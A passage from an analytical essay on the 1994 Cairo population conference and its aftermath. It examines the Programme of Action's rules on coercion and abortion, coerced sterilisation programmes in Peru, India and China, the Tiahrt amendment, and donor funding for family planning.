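That rule is broad, which makes it easier to evade. When delegates discussed a similar passage in Principle 8, China proposed adding "without any form of coercion" and deleting the draft's references to specific forms. The final principle has the general phrase and no list. An official who withholds a bonus can deny that this is coercion, which would be harder if the ban named lost bonuses. Another general ban, in the chapter on the family, became broader by accident. Egypt, Pakistan and Morocco objected to the words "other unions" in a sentence against coercion in marriage and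 family life. Delegates deleted the whole phrase about marriage, which left governments with a duty to eliminate all forms of coercion in their policies.

The Cairo Programme of Action did not ban incentives and disincentives. Paragraph 7.12 observes that most such schemes had only a marginal effect on fertility and that some were counterproductive. Paragraph 7.22 encourages governments to put "most of their efforts" into education and voluntary measures instead. A government could therefore keep paying people to accept sterilisation if the payments remained a small part of its programme and nobody considered them coercive. The objection to incentives is mainly practical, so it would be weaker wherever a scheme worked. The Bucharest plan was stricter about family allowances, which it said governments should not, in principle, cut to reduce births.

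### Slower population growth as a continuing aim

The delegates at Cairo still wanted slower population growth. In paragraph 3.14, they wrote that slower growth had given many countries more time to prepare for future increases, which made it easier to reduce poverty and protect the environment. They added that reaching a stable level of fertility even ten years sooner could considerably improve the quality of life. In paragraph 6.3, they set the objective of helping countries through the demographic transition "as soon as possible", with full respect for human rights.

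UN projections at the time ranged from 7.9 billion to 11.9 billion people in 2050, with a medium figure of 9.8 billion. According to the preamble, carrying out the Programme of Action would keep growth below the medium projection. Slower growth was an expected result of better health, education and contraception, much as Sinding had calculated, and the preamble sets no population target for governments.

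These passages support Brown and Hardee's view that later readers, more than the delegates, dropped the concern with population. The Cairo text is firmer about the benefits of slower population growth than the Bucharest text, in which governments conceded only that population trends could create additional difficulties at certain stages of development.

The Center for Reproductive Law & Policy shared Bella Abzug's worry that governments might value women's education mainly as a way to lower fertility. Delegates had partly anticipated this problem in paragraph 4.1 of the agreement by describing women's empowerment as "a highly important end in itself" before mentioning its usefulness for development. But in paragraph 3.16 they presented ending discrimination against women as a condition for, among other things, balancing population with resources.

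### The abortion compromise

Delegates spent much of the conference on abortion, although few asked for an international right to it. The American vice president, Al Gore, said in his opening speech that the United States did not seek one. Delegates disagreed over whether governments could mention legal abortion in the agreement without appearing to approve of it.

On Tuesday 6 September the committee began discussing paragraph 8.25, working mostly from a version the European Union had proposed in April. That evening the session's chairman, Nicolaas Biegman of the Netherlands, circulated a compromise containing the words "legal abortion". Malta's delegate said a country could not be expected to legalise something it considered illegal. Guatemala compared legal abortion to legal robbery or rape, while Zambia called the reference to legal abortion its "rock bottom" position. Since the full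 committee was making no progress, a small group chaired by Pakistan took over. It included Iran, Egypt, Norway, the United States, Malta and several other countries, and it had a text by Thursday evening.

The group replaced "legal abortion" with the condition that where abortion "is not against the law, such abortion should be safe". A government that bans abortion could accept the new wording because it does not recommend a change in the law. In exchange, the countries that wanted more obtained commitments to treat unsafe abortion as a major public health concern and to provide medical care for complications in all cases, including after illegal abortions. The paragraph opens with the rule from Mexico City that nobody should promote abortion as a method of family planning, and it leaves any change in the law to each country.

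The same dispute changed the definition of reproductive health. The draft gave people a right to methods of "fertility regulation", a term that in the World Health Organization's working definition included ending unwanted pregnancies. Delegates changed the term to "regulation of fertility", which had no official definition, and limited the right to methods that are not against the law.

The compromise helped women most where abortion was already legal but dangerous, because governments there had agreed to make it safe. Women in countries with strict bans gained a claim to counselling and to treatment if an illegal abortion went wrong, but not to a safe abortion. The Center for Reproductive Law & Policy also worried that leaving the matter to national legislatures seemed to exclude courts and human rights bodies.

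### Reservations and legal force

No government blocked the Programme of Action, but many entered reservations, which are statements of the parts a government does not accept or will interpret in its own way. The United Nations' *Report of the International Conference on Population and Development* (1995) lists fifteen countries that commented or entered reservations on chapter VII, on reproductive rights, and seven that did so on chapter VIII, which contains the abortion paragraph. Others made statements about the whole text.

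Most of the Latin American objections concerned abortion. Argentina accepted the right to life on the understanding that life begins at conception, and Honduras accepted reproductive health and rights only if the terms excluded abortion. Several Muslim countries reserved the right to follow Islamic law. Jordan said it would read "individuals" as meaning married couples, a limit that the committee had rejected. Guatemala reserved its position on all of chapter VII, arguing that the conference had no mandate to create rights.

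The Holy See, which represents the Vatican in diplomacy, had refused to join the agreements at Bucharest and Mexico City. At Cairo it joined part of the consensus for the first time, but not on the chapters about reproductive rights and health. It nonetheless praised the document's stand against all forms of coercion in population policy. Feminists who considered the Vatican their main opponent at Cairo therefore shared its opposition to coercion, the point that most directly separated the new policy from the old.

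The reservations probably mattered less than the document's weak legal force. The Programme of Action is an annex to a conference resolution, so a government that ignores it breaks no treaty. Its recommendations mostly use words such as "should" and "are urged". The chapter on principles opens by making their implementation "the sovereign right of each country", consistent with national laws, respectful of religious and ethical values, and in line with universally recognised human rights. Delegates negotiated over this passage until the last day of committee work. They then began chapter VII with a reference to it, as one of the concessions made for agreement on reproductive rights.

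The Center for Reproductive Law & Policy asked what would happen if a policy complied with national law but violated human rights, and found no answer in the Programme of Action. Governments agreed in paragraph 7.17 to monitor their own family planning services for abuses, so a ministry could end up investigating a practice it had ordered. Paragraph 7.18 adds a monitoring role for non-governmental organisations but gives them no power to compel anyone. A woman sterilised by a clinic without her consent would still need a national law or a human rights treaty to win a case. Campaigners could quote the Programme to embarrass a government that had accepted it, and the Center urged them to work out how to do so.

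### What the services would cost

Chapter XIII contains estimates of what the new services and some population research would cost in developing countries and in the formerly communist countries of Europe and Asia. In 1993 dollars, the total rises from $17 billion in 2000 to $21.7 billion in 2015. Governments expected these countries to pay up to two thirds and asked foreign donors for $5.7 billion in 2000 and $7.2 billion in 2015.

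| Part of the programme | 2000, $ billion | 2015, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Family planning | 10.2 | 13.8 |
| Other basic reproductive health services | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| Prevention of HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Research, data and policy analysis | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Family planning's share of the money rises from 60 per cent in 2000 to 64 per cent in 2015, while governments were supposed to be moving beyond it. The Center for Reproductive Law & Policy cited the 2015 figures as evidence that the financial commitment to wider reproductive health did not match the language.

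The comparison is a fair warning, but it exaggerates the gap. The family planning figure includes the cost of a delivery system that the other reproductive health services would also use, and that system accounts for about 65 per cent of the cost of the whole programme. Emergency care for difficult births was supposed to come from general health budgets. The figures were also experts' estimates of what countries would need, and no government had promised to pay them. Still, a finance minister who wanted to change as little as possible could fund the family planning row and postpone the reproductive health row.

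### Racism, consumption and past coercion

Critics such as Rosalind Petchesky complained that the agreement left out racism and colonialism. At Bucharest in 1974, governments had named colonial domination, racial discrimination and apartheid among the greatest obstacles to development. None of the fifteen principles adopted at Cairo mentions colonial rule, partly because most colonies were independent by then and apartheid had just ended. The Cairo agreement does mention race, for instance in the principle that everyone has equal rights and in a passage on vulnerability to HIV. Petchesky's criticism also applies to the Bucharest plan, because it treated racism and colonialism as causes of poverty but did not address whether birth control programmes had singled out people by race.

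The Cairo agreement covers consumption in rich countries well, a subject India and Egypt had complained about at Bucharest. The preamble attributes environmental damage to unsustainable production and consumption, along with population growth and poverty. In paragraph 3.9, governments agreed that developed countries should take the lead in changing their habits. Critics could more fairly object that the agreement set no figures for this change, whereas its chapter on costs gives family planning a budget in five-year steps.

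The agreement covers past coercion in much less detail. Paragraph 7.12 mentions that many governments "experimented" with incentives and disincentives over the past century, then judges these schemes by their effect on fertility. The next paragraph credits family planning programmes with helping to lower average births per woman in developing countries from six or seven to three or four. The family planning section names no country that had used force, and it offers no apology, inquiry or compensation to victims such as the men whom police took from Uttawar in 1976.

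This omission was probably hard to avoid because delegates negotiated by consensus, and India, China and Indonesia were all taking part. A paragraph about the Emergency or the Chinese campaign of 1983 could have lost the conference the support of the governments whose future conduct mattered most. Feminists and planners got those governments to agree to a rule against quotas without making them admit what their own quotas had done.

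## Coercion in national programmes after 1994

Peru and India had both adopted the Cairo agreement, but their policies moved in opposite directions in early 1996. In February, Peru's health ministry approved a reproductive health programme that soon gave clinic staff monthly sterilisation quotas. In April, India abolished the national contraceptive targets it had used for thirty years. China continued to limit most urban couples to one child until 2015.

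Many governments changed their laws after Cairo. El Feki (2004) cites in *The Birth of Reproductive Health* a UNFPA survey of 151 countries, more than a third of which had introduced legislation on reproductive rights. But a good law is weak evidence of what happens in clinics. Peru's 1996 sterilisation manual described counselling as the way to a free, voluntary and informed decision, but health workers ignored it for the next two years.

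### India after the end of central targets

India tried out a "target-free approach" in selected areas in 1995 and extended it to the whole country in April 1996. Nurse-midwives asked households what contraception they wanted, and health centres and districts added up the answers to plan their supplies. These local figures were supposed to replace the targets set in Delhi.

At first, many workers did not know how to estimate demand, and some understood "target-free" to mean that family planning was no longer their job. Sterilisations fell by a little over a tenth in the first year and recovered most of the loss in the next. After the Emergency they had fallen by about 90 per cent. The drop in 1996 was much smaller, probably because in some places most women were already choosing the operation, and in others local officials had kept up the pressure.

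In 1997 the government renamed the approach "community needs assessment" and placed it within a new Reproductive and Child Health programme. The mix of contraceptives hardly widened. The share of married women relying on female sterilisation rose from 27 per cent in 1992–93 to 34 per cent in 1998–99 and 38 per cent in 2019–21, while vasectomy almost disappeared.

State and district officials also brought targets back under other names, such as "expected levels of achievement", which a nurse could find hard to tell from a quota. In 2012 Human Rights Watch reported that health workers in Gujarat faced threats of pay cuts or dismissal if they missed their sterilisation numbers. The central government could truthfully say it had not set these numbers. Several states also barred people with more than two children from village councils, and in 2003 the Supreme Court upheld Haryana's version of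 the rule. The ban in paragraph 7.12 of the Cairo agreement did not cover this penalty or China's fines. Andhra Pradesh repealed its rule in 2024, after its leaders began to worry about too few births.

The worst of the publicised disasters happened in November 2014 in the central state of Chhattisgarh. Woskie and Roseman (2025), in *Contemporary human rights violations in female sterilization care*, describe how a surgical team sterilised 83 women in 90 minutes in an abandoned hospital without running water. Government standards allowed a surgeon 30 operations a day. The team used bicycle pumps to inflate the women's abdomens, and two days later it sterilised another 54 women at three nearby sites. At least 60 women fell ill with vomiting, pain and trouble breathing, and at least 13 died.

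State officials blamed contaminated antibiotics for the deaths, but the cause remained in dispute. Even if the tablets killed the women, the pace of the operations shows that the state valued high numbers of sterilisations. Earlier that year it had honoured the surgeon for performing 50,000 of them.

The operations took place at a "sterilisation camp", a temporary site where a visiting team performs one operation on many women in a day. Devika Biswas, a health activist, had already asked the Supreme Court to act against such camps. In January 2012 a surgeon in Bihar had sterilised 53 women in about two hours in a school building. In its judgment in *Devika Biswas v. Union of India* on 14 September 2016, the court noted 363 deaths from sterilisation between 2010 and 2013. It told the governments to phase out the camps within three years and warned them against informal targets. It also asked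 them to reconsider incentives, since poverty left some people with "no meaningful choice" and made them easy to coerce.

Mass sterilisations continued after the deadline. In August 2022 four women died in Telangana after a surgical team sterilised 34 women at a health centre in one day. Even closing every camp would have addressed only a small part of the problem. Woskie and Roseman used a national household survey from 2019–21 to find out where women had been sterilised and whether anyone had paid them. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

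| Place of operation | Women in survey | Received a payment | Of those paid, received more than they spent | Of all women, received more than they spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterilisation camp | 7,684 | 74.8% | 27.5% | 21% |
| Public hospital | 77,766 | 63.5% | 39.3% | 25% |
| Community health centre | 49,699 | 72.9% | 30.6% | 22% |
| Primary health centre | 15,761 | 68.2% | 34.1% | 23% |
| Private hospital | 26,569 | 5.5% | 95.0% | 5% |

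Only about 4 per cent of the women had been to a camp, and payment was common in every kind of public clinic. The government describes the money as compensation for the costs of the operation, as it did in the 1960s. This is accurate for most of the women, since the payment did not exceed their costs. Woskie and Roseman also report that 46.8 per cent of paid women nationally received more than they spent, but that is hard to reconcile with the rows above, which average about 36 per cent.

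A payment larger than a woman's expenses does not prove that the money changed her mind, since she may have lost wages that the survey did not count or wanted the operation anyway. The survey also includes women sterilised long before the 2016 judgment, so it cannot measure how well the states obeyed the ruling. It does show that India still has a system of payments built around one permanent method, sterilisation. Local health workers also often receive money for each woman they bring in.

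### Peru's reproductive health programme

President Alberto Fujimori presented birth control as a way to help poor women. In September 1995 Peru legalised sterilisation as a method of family planning, and that month he defended his policy against the Catholic Church at the United Nations women's conference in Beijing. His government called its new programme the National Programme of Reproductive Health and Family Planning 1996–2000. In the resolution approving it, the ministry promised the "unrestricted exercise of the right to reproductive health", immediately after stating that population policy aimed for a rate of growth suited to the country's development.

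The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' first judgment on the campaign, issued in November 2025, contains much of the evidence on what followed. The court cites a Peruvian congressional investigation that counted 314,605 women and 24,563 men sterilised under the programme. Staff concentrated on Indigenous women and on poor women in the countryside and on the outskirts of cities.

The ministry's orders show how the quotas worked. A notice to health workers in Huancavelica, a poor region in the Andes, told permanent staff to recruit two patients a month for sterilisation and some other groups of staff to recruit three. The notice said they would not be paid for this because recruitment was compulsory. At the end of the year, staff would receive certificates that counted towards their careers, and the ministry would reward the clinic with the lowest costs. In October 1997, a memorandum in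 the northern region of Piura ordered a health worker to find two patients that month or face losing their contract.

The pressure came from the top of the government. Between April 1997 and March 1998, the health minister sent Fujimori reports on goals, expected monthly averages and performance. In July 1997 the minister wrote that the pace of operations needed to hold until November, because the holidays made December a month of "low production". He had also hired midwives for the areas with the strongest "cultural resistance".

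Staff in turn pressured patients. Women told newspapers that they had agreed to the operation in return for food. Peasant leaders reported that nurses waited for families at farmers' markets and cut the food aid of mothers who refused. *A Decade After Cairo* reports that workers in some Andean towns first offered food and clothing, then turned to intimidation and humiliation when the gifts failed.

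In January 1998 Peru's ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints against the state, challenged the goals, and the ministry defended them in the language of the Cairo conference. It replied that every health programme needs goals to plan its resources, and that its own came from estimates of unmet need. It added that these were not quotas for particular clinics or workers, and that nobody would lose a contract for missing them. On paper this defence matched paragraph 7.12, but the Piura memorandum, issued five months earlier, had broken the rule by threatening workers who fell short.

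The ombudsman's inquiries also found that staff often did not follow the consent procedure. Investigators interviewed 56 women, of whom 35 said they had signed an authorisation, two of them after the operation. About a third of the 56 felt that someone had imposed the method on them. One had asked for an injection, but the clinic had none. In 90 operations that required the official consent form, staff had used it in 19 and completed it in 11. The ombudsman also received 17 complaints of deaths. Most of the cases investigated came from complaints, so the proportions cannot be applied to all 314,605 women.

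The ministry changed its practice quickly once it came under pressure. In March 1998 it required two counselling sessions and a wait of at least 72 hours before sterilisation. It also dropped its goal of sending every woman treated for childbirth or abortion home with a contraceptive, and promised them all counselling instead. Sterilisations of women, which had risen to about 110,000 in 1997, fell to about 26,000 in 1998. This drop is strong evidence that much of the earlier demand had come from the quotas. The changes did not end the abuse. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which investigates complaints before they reach the court, still heard of forced sterilisations when it visited in 1999.

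### Counting the victims and closing the case

Nobody knows how many Peruvians were sterilised against their will. Jara (2026), in *Nueva batalla jurídica para romper impunidad de esterilizaciones forzadas en Perú*, says more than 300,000 women were sterilised without consent, but that is roughly the total for all operations on women. The Center for Reproductive Rights' *Seeking Justice for Women Forcibly Sterilized in Peru* counts 272,000 operations between 1996 and 2001, with missing or incomplete consent records in 59 per cent of cases, and almost 7,000 women sterilised by force. The Center, which criticised the Cairo text in 1994 under its earlier name, helped to bring the case to the Inter-American Court. Consent records cannot settle the number, because a form may be missing for a voluntary operation or signed by a woman who was coerced.

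In June 1997 Celia Ramos, a 34-year-old mother of three, went to her village clinic in Piura, Peru, to see a dentist. Nurses then visited her home repeatedly to persuade her to be sterilised. She had signed a form by 3 July, when a team operated on her and 14 other women in a room it had fitted out for the day. Ramos had a severe allergic reaction, and the clinic lacked the drugs and equipment to treat it. She died 19 days later. Her husband filed a complaint but dropped it after a settlement with the regional health authority, and a prosecutor closed the case that December.

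The criminal investigation into the whole campaign had an even longer history. Prosecutors closed it in 2009, reopened it in 2011 and closed it again in 2014. A higher prosecutor overturned that decision, but prosecutors closed the case a third time in 2016, relying partly on Ramos's signature. After another appeal, a judge opened proceedings against Fujimori and his former ministers in December 2021. Peru's Supreme Court annulled that order in 2023, and Fujimori died the next year.

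The Inter-American Court held Peru responsible for Celia Ramos's forced sterilisation and death. It released the judgment on 5 March 2026, according to *The Celia Ramos Ruling and the Long Fight for Justice in Peru* (Carranza Ko, 2026). The official summary, *Caso Ramos Durand y otros vs. Perú* (2026), describes the programme as a state policy to promote mass sterilisation, organised from the highest levels of government. The court rejected the signed form as proof of consent because staff had pressed Ramos at home without properly explaining the risks or alternatives. It ordered Peru to continue the investigation, apologise publicly, pay for the family's psychological care and write new rules on consent.

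Peru's prosecutors closed the investigation into forced sterilisations again on 22 October 2026. La Nación's *Fiscalía de Perú archiva caso por miles de esterilizaciones forzosas* reports that the case covered 4,172 women with serious injuries and five who had died. The 52 suspects included three former health ministers, one of whom, Alejandro Aguinaga, is now a senator. The prosecutor accepted that there were signs of crimes against humanity, according to Crónica Viva's *Las esterilizaciones forzadas fueron parte de la política fujimorista durante la dictadura* (2026). But a 2024 law forbids applying that label to acts before July 2002, and without the label the time limit for prosecution had run out. *Esterilizaciones forzadas* (Bianchi, 2026) says the law was promoted by Fuerza Popular, the political movement of Fujimori, whose daughter is now Peru's president.

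The victims' lawyers have returned to the Inter-American Court, which they say had expressly forbidden Peru to use time limits or amnesties in this case. Eljuri (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Cidh exige revertir el archivo del caso de esterilizaciones forzadas en Perú*, that the Inter-American Commission had asked Peru to reverse its closure of the case. The lawyers are also at risk from a 2025 law that makes it a very serious offence for Peruvian organisations to spend foreign aid on legal action against the state. The court has told Peru not to use the law against the group representing Ramos's family.

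### The Tiahrt amendment

Reports from Peru reached the US Congress in early 1998, partly through Steven Mosher's Population Research Institute. That October Congress adopted an amendment by Todd Tiahrt, a Republican from Kansas, which set conditions for family planning projects that receive American aid. It has five rules:

- Providers may not have quotas or targets for births, contraceptive users or users of a particular method.
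- Projects may not pay people to accept contraception, or pay staff for reaching a target.
- Nobody may lose a right or benefit, such as food aid, for refusing contraception.
- Users must receive understandable information about a method's benefits, risks and side effects.
- Experimental methods are allowed only in a scientific study whose participants know the possible risks.

The first rule still permits numerical estimates for budgets and planning, so it makes the same distinction as paragraph 7.12. The other rules go further than Cairo, where delegates had only called most incentives ineffective. The amendment bans these incentives, and it specifically mentions the withdrawal of benefits that Peruvian mothers had described. It also has some legal force, because USAID must report violations to Congress within 60 days of confirming them.

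The amendment's weakness is that it applies only to American projects. A government that pays for sterilisations with its own money, as India does, can ignore it elsewhere. Woskie and Roseman add that such restrictions may discourage honest reporting, because an organisation that admits a problem could lose its funding. They offer no evidence of how often this happens, but the incentive is real. The amendment is still the clearest case of a donor turning the Cairo principle into a rule that its staff had to enforce, and it came from conservatives who mostly disliked the rest of the Cairo agreement.

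### China's birth limits and the pilot counties

China adopted the Cairo agreement but kept its limits on births. In 1995, its family planning commission began an experiment in a few relatively prosperous counties, where clinics offered women more information and a choice of contraceptives. Previously, officials had often told women to have an IUD fitted after their first child and to be sterilised after their second.

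From 1998, UNFPA supported a larger experiment in 32 counties, about one in ninety of China's counties and urban districts. The government agreed to remove birth quotas and contraceptive targets there. UNFPA later reported that women in these counties had more choice of methods and fewer abortions. These results are encouraging but hard to interpret, because the government had helped choose the counties and fertility was already low in much of the country.

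In 2001 the Population Research Institute accused UNFPA of working alongside officials who forced women to have abortions in one of the pilot counties. Several foreign delegations investigated UNFPA's work in China, including one from the US State Department in 2002. El Feki reports that they found no evidence that UNFPA had abetted coercion, though the US government still withheld its contribution. The State Department's team did object to the heavy fines that couples in China paid for unauthorised children.

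Both findings can be correct. A pilot county could stop giving nurses quotas and let a woman choose her own contraceptive, while she still faced a legal fine for having more children than the limit allowed. The experiment changed how officials treated women who stayed within the limit, but the limit was national policy.

Officials in parts of China continued to use coercion. In 2005 Chen Guangcheng, a blind self-taught lawyer, documented forced abortions and sterilisations in Linyi, in eastern China, and a court later sent him to prison. In 2010 officials in the southern city of Puning detained relatives of people who refused sterilisation. In 2012 officials in Shaanxi forced Feng Jianmei to have an abortion about seven months into her pregnancy, after her family failed to pay a fine.

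The Chinese government announced the end of the one-child policy in October 2015 and allowed all couples two children from January 2016. In 2021 it raised the limit to three and abolished the fines, and since 2025 it has paid parents a yearly subsidy for each young child. Concern about an ageing population and a shrinking workforce explains these changes better than the Cairo agreement does, because the government kept the one-child policy for 21 years after the agreement.

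The authorities tightened birth control in Xinjiang, in the far west, as they relaxed it in the rest of China. The region's birth rate fell by about half between 2017 and 2019, and in 2018 its sterilisation rate was more than seven times the national one. Woskie and Roseman quote a county directive of June 2020 that counted married women as "trustworthy" if they had adopted long-term contraception. People whom officials called untrustworthy could be sent to an internment camp. In 2022 the UN human rights office found credible indications that the authorities had violated reproductive rights in Xinjiang through coercive birth control. Most of the women affected were Uyghurs and other Muslims. China wanted more births overall but fewer among a minority, which is closer to the older eugenic idea of population policy than to a neo-Malthusian one.

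### Why governments accepted the new language

*Reactions of Developing-Country Elites to International Population Policy* (Nancy Luke and Susan Cotts Watkins, 2002) uses interviews with officials and other influential people in Bangladesh, Ghana, Jordan, Malawi and Senegal to examine how national elites responded to the Cairo conference. Some welcomed the new agenda. But dependence on foreign donors was an important reason for accepting it, and governments could adopt its language while still prioritising family planning in practice.

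This explanation fits small countries that depend on aid, where an official who wants a grant has good reason to describe a clinic in the donor's terms. It works less well for India and China, which paid for most of their own programmes and were powerful enough to refuse donors' demands. Peru falls in between, because it received American aid for family planning but Fujimori also used women's rights to answer his Catholic opponents at home. Luke and Watkins's evidence helps explain why so many governments sounded alike after 1994. It is also a reason to give official statements little weight when judging what those governments' clinics did.

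### Sterilisation without valid consent

Most people now hear of forced sterilisation through scandals and court cases. Woskie and Roseman argue that this makes it look rarer than it is, because a case needs a victim who knows she was wronged and can find a lawyer. They prefer to measure whether ordinary patients had what valid consent requires. According to the requirements seven UN agencies listed in 2014, a patient should, for example, know that the operation is permanent, have other methods to choose from, and be free from incentives and threats.

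Surveys from 29 countries asked women whether a provider had told them about other contraceptive methods, about the side effects of their own method, and about what to do if side effects occurred. Only 28 per cent of sterilised women answered yes to all three questions. The share was higher among women using other methods, even though they could stop using theirs.

The figure is probably a fair guide to poor counselling, but it does not mean that clinics coerced the other 72 per cent. Some women had been sterilised years earlier and may have forgotten the conversation, and others would have chosen the operation anyway. The questions also omit the most important fact, that sterilisation is permanent, so even a woman who answered yes to all three may have lacked information she needed.

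Woskie and Roseman looked for a lack of alternatives using a measure that economists apply to monopolies. They squared each contraceptive's percentage share of users and added the results, so a country where everyone used one method would score 10,000. North Korea scored 9,040 because more than 95 per cent of its users had an IUD. Women there might prefer IUDs, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of them would choose the same device if they had a real choice, so such a score is a reason to investigate.

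Their American example is less secure, because it is better evidence of meaningless consent in detention than of a sterilisation campaign. In 2020 women held at an immigration detention centre in Georgia alleged that a doctor had removed their wombs without proper consent. A Senate investigation in 2022 did not confirm the reports of mass hysterectomies, but found that detained women appeared to have undergone excessive and often unnecessary gynaecological procedures. One woman said that staff had handed her a tablet to sign with no explanation.

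Under the UN agencies' guidance, an incentive can be enough to make a sterilisation involuntary. That standard makes sense for an operation that is hard to reverse, but it puts an Indian woman who wanted the operation and made a small profit in the same broad category as Celia Ramos. The two cases need different remedies. India could stop paying more for one method than for others, while Ramos's family needs a criminal prosecution.

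### Where practice changed

All three governments adopted the Cairo agreement, so adopting it cannot explain the differences between them. How health workers were treated when they missed a target explains more. In Peru the ministry had imposed the quotas, and sterilisations fell steeply within months of its dropping them. In India the central government gave up its targets but left the states with the same staff, payments and habits, and many states continued as before.

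It also mattered whether anyone outside the health ministry could investigate and be heard. Peru's government was authoritarian, but an ombudsman collected cases, newspapers published them, and Congress in the United States, a donor to Peru, asked questions. Feminists and Catholic bishops, who disagreed on almost everything else, both gathered evidence against the campaign. India's Supreme Court could order the camps to close, but it depended on state governments to obey. In China, Chen Guangcheng went to prison for collecting similar cases.

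Governments' wish for fewer births is also part of the explanation, but a smaller part than it may seem. China dropped its general limits on births when its government began to want more children. India's fertility had fallen to 2.0 births per woman by 2019–21, slightly below the level that keeps a population stable, yet its clinics still relied mainly on sterilisation and paid women to undergo it. Programmes can keep the surgeons, budgets and payment schedules they acquired when governments feared population growth, even after that fear has passed.

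Three countries are too few to separate these causes, and these three are the best-known failures. Governments that had never used quotas had little to change after 1994, and their clinics left fewer records of abuse. The comparison between 1997 and 1998 in Peru is unusually clear, however, because the orders to health workers changed while the president, the clinics and the language of reproductive rights stayed the same.

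## Money and political support after 1994

Ending quotas cost governments little, but the other services on the Cairo list were expensive. Governments expected foreign donors to pay about a third of the cost.

### What donors and governments spent

The table compares the third of the costs that donors were expected to cover, as UNFPA reports it, with UN figures for what they gave. The last column roughly adjusts for inflation using American consumer prices.

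| Year | Asked of donors, 1993 dollars | Given, dollars of the day | Given, 1993 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $5.7 billion | About $2.6 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 2010 | $6.8 billion | Almost $11 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2015 | $7.2 billion | $12.3 billion (projection for 2013) | $7.6 billion |

Donors gave less than half of the target amount for 2000. They seem to have passed the target by 2010, when the United Nations counted almost $11 billion in aid for population activities.

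Most of the increase went to work on HIV. By UN counts, family planning's share of this aid fell from about 55 per cent in 1995 to about 5 per cent in 2007, while the share for HIV and other sexually transmitted infections rose from 9 per cent to about 75 per cent. Annual funding for family planning also fell in absolute terms, from $723 million to $338 million. At Cairo, HIV prevention had made up only 8 per cent of the budget for 2000, and effective treatment did not yet exist.

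The HIV money would probably have come without the Cairo agreement. AIDS was killing about two million people a year by the mid-2000s, and President George W. Bush, who opposed much of the reproductive rights agenda, started PEPFAR, the largest donor programme against the disease. Counting this spending towards the Cairo target makes the agreement look better funded than it was.

In 2009 UNFPA revised the estimates to include AIDS treatment and current prices. This raised the estimated cost for 2010 from $20.5 billion to $64.7 billion, of which donors were supposed to pay $21.6 billion. Donors who had met the 1994 target were only halfway to the new one.

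Developing countries' own spending is harder to judge. UNFPA estimated total spending in 2008 at $30.8 billion, or $19.7 billion without the donors' part. Adjusted for inflation, that is close to the two thirds that the Cairo estimates assigned to these countries. But a UN report a few years later gave a rough figure of $54.7 billion for their spending. An increase that large probably reflects a change in what the UN counted more than a sudden rise in spending.

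Family planning aid recovered after a 2012 summit in London, where governments and foundations promised new money for contraception. KFF, an American health policy research organisation, has tracked the aid since then, and Wexler, Kates and Lief (2025), in *Donor Government Funding for Family Planning in 2024*, report a peak of $1.58 billion in 2019. If donors had paid a third of the Cairo family planning budget for 2015, they would have given $4.6 billion in 1993 dollars. Adjusted for inflation, the peak was about a fifth of that. The true gap was smaller, because the Cairo budget included clinics and staff that other services would share, but donors never funded contraception on the scale planned.

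### The charge that Cairo weakened family planning

Malcolm Potts and other family planning specialists hold the Cairo agreement partly responsible for this neglect. They argue that Coale and Hoover had given finance ministers a reason to treat contraception as an investment, but after Cairo it became one of many health ministry programs, competing for money with hospitals, vaccines and AIDS drugs. If clinics then ran short of supplies and stopped sending workers to villages, women who wanted to avoid pregnancy would have gone without contraception, and fertility would have stopped falling.

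Some of what followed fits this account. Brown and Hardee point out that the Millennium Development Goals, which guided aid from 2000 to 2015, at first left out reproductive health. In Kenya, average births per woman fell from about eight in the late 1970s to 4.7 in 1998, but the figure was 4.9 in the next survey, in 2003. The share of married women using modern contraception stayed at about 32 per cent between those two surveys.

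But two months after the Cairo conference, Republicans won control of the US Congress, and they soon cut family planning aid by about a third. Population Connection Action, a group that campaigns for a stable world population, calculates in *International Family Planning Funding* that American funding before the 2025 cuts was 45 per cent below its 1995 level, adjusted for inflation. The Republicans were hostile to abortion and to foreign aid in general, and a better economic argument probably would not have won them over.

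In Kenya, about one adult in ten had HIV by the late 1990s, and the epidemic took up nurses' time as well as money. Some demographers also trace part of Africa's stalled fertility decline to the 1980s, when debt and budget cuts kept many girls out of school. Those girls reached their main childbearing years around 2000, so any effect on fertility would have occurred whatever governments had agreed in Cairo. Kenyan wives were also slightly less likely in 2003 than in 1998 to say they wanted no more children, which a shortage of contraceptives cannot explain.

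The economic argument had also lost force before Cairo, because the National Academy of Sciences had cast doubt on it in 1986. But national governments kept using it after the conference. Brown and Hardee cite a review of 15 population policies that African and Asian authorities adopted after it, all of which aimed to lower fertility. Between 2015 and 2019, 69 governments told the UN that they had policies to reduce births.

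Around 2000, economists began to write about a "demographic dividend", which gave finance ministers a new version of the economic argument for lower birth rates. When birth rates fall quickly, a country has more workers for each child and old person for a few decades, and its income can grow faster if those workers find jobs. The idea extends Coale and Hoover's argument about dependent children to the years when those children are old enough to work. Several African governments built their population policies around the dividend.

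Rwanda's experience gives some support to both sides. Its government treated rapid population growth as an obstacle to development, and the share of married women using modern contraception rose from about 10 per cent in 2005 to 45 per cent in 2010. That supports Potts's belief that leaders act faster when they worry about population growth. But Rwanda did this a decade after the Cairo agreement, with donors' help, so the agreement did not stop a government that wanted to act. Kenya's fertility also began to fall again, to 3.4 children per woman by 2022, with the agreement still in place.

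The Cairo agreement probably made it harder for donors to argue for contraception as a priority of its own, but its effect on African fertility looks small compared with the effects of HIV, schooling and American politics.

### The defence of the rights frame

Defenders of the agreement answer that family planning would have had fewer supporters without it. By 1994 the older arguments for population control had lost most of their force, and rights gave governments a respectable reason to continue. Brown and Hardee quote the demographer Rachel Robinson, who found that adopting a population policy became a way for African governments to show their commitment to human rights. Policies written after Cairo used the word "rights" an average of 8.8 times, compared with 6.4 before. These counts don't show whether anyone paid for the services, but they suggest that the language of rights made such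 policies easier to adopt.

A better argument for the reproductive health framing is that it justifies providing contraception even where fertility is already low. Two thirds of the world's countries now have fewer births than they need to keep their populations stable, and 55 governments told the UN they wanted to raise fertility. A government that provides contraception only to slow population growth has a reason to stop once it wants more births. Iran once ran one of the most successful family planning programmes in the world, but when its leaders decided they wanted more births, they ended free contraception in public clinics and restricted sterilisation. Iranian women can object that they have a right to decide on childbearing, whereas the demographic argument would now support the restrictions.

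### Restoring population to the discussion

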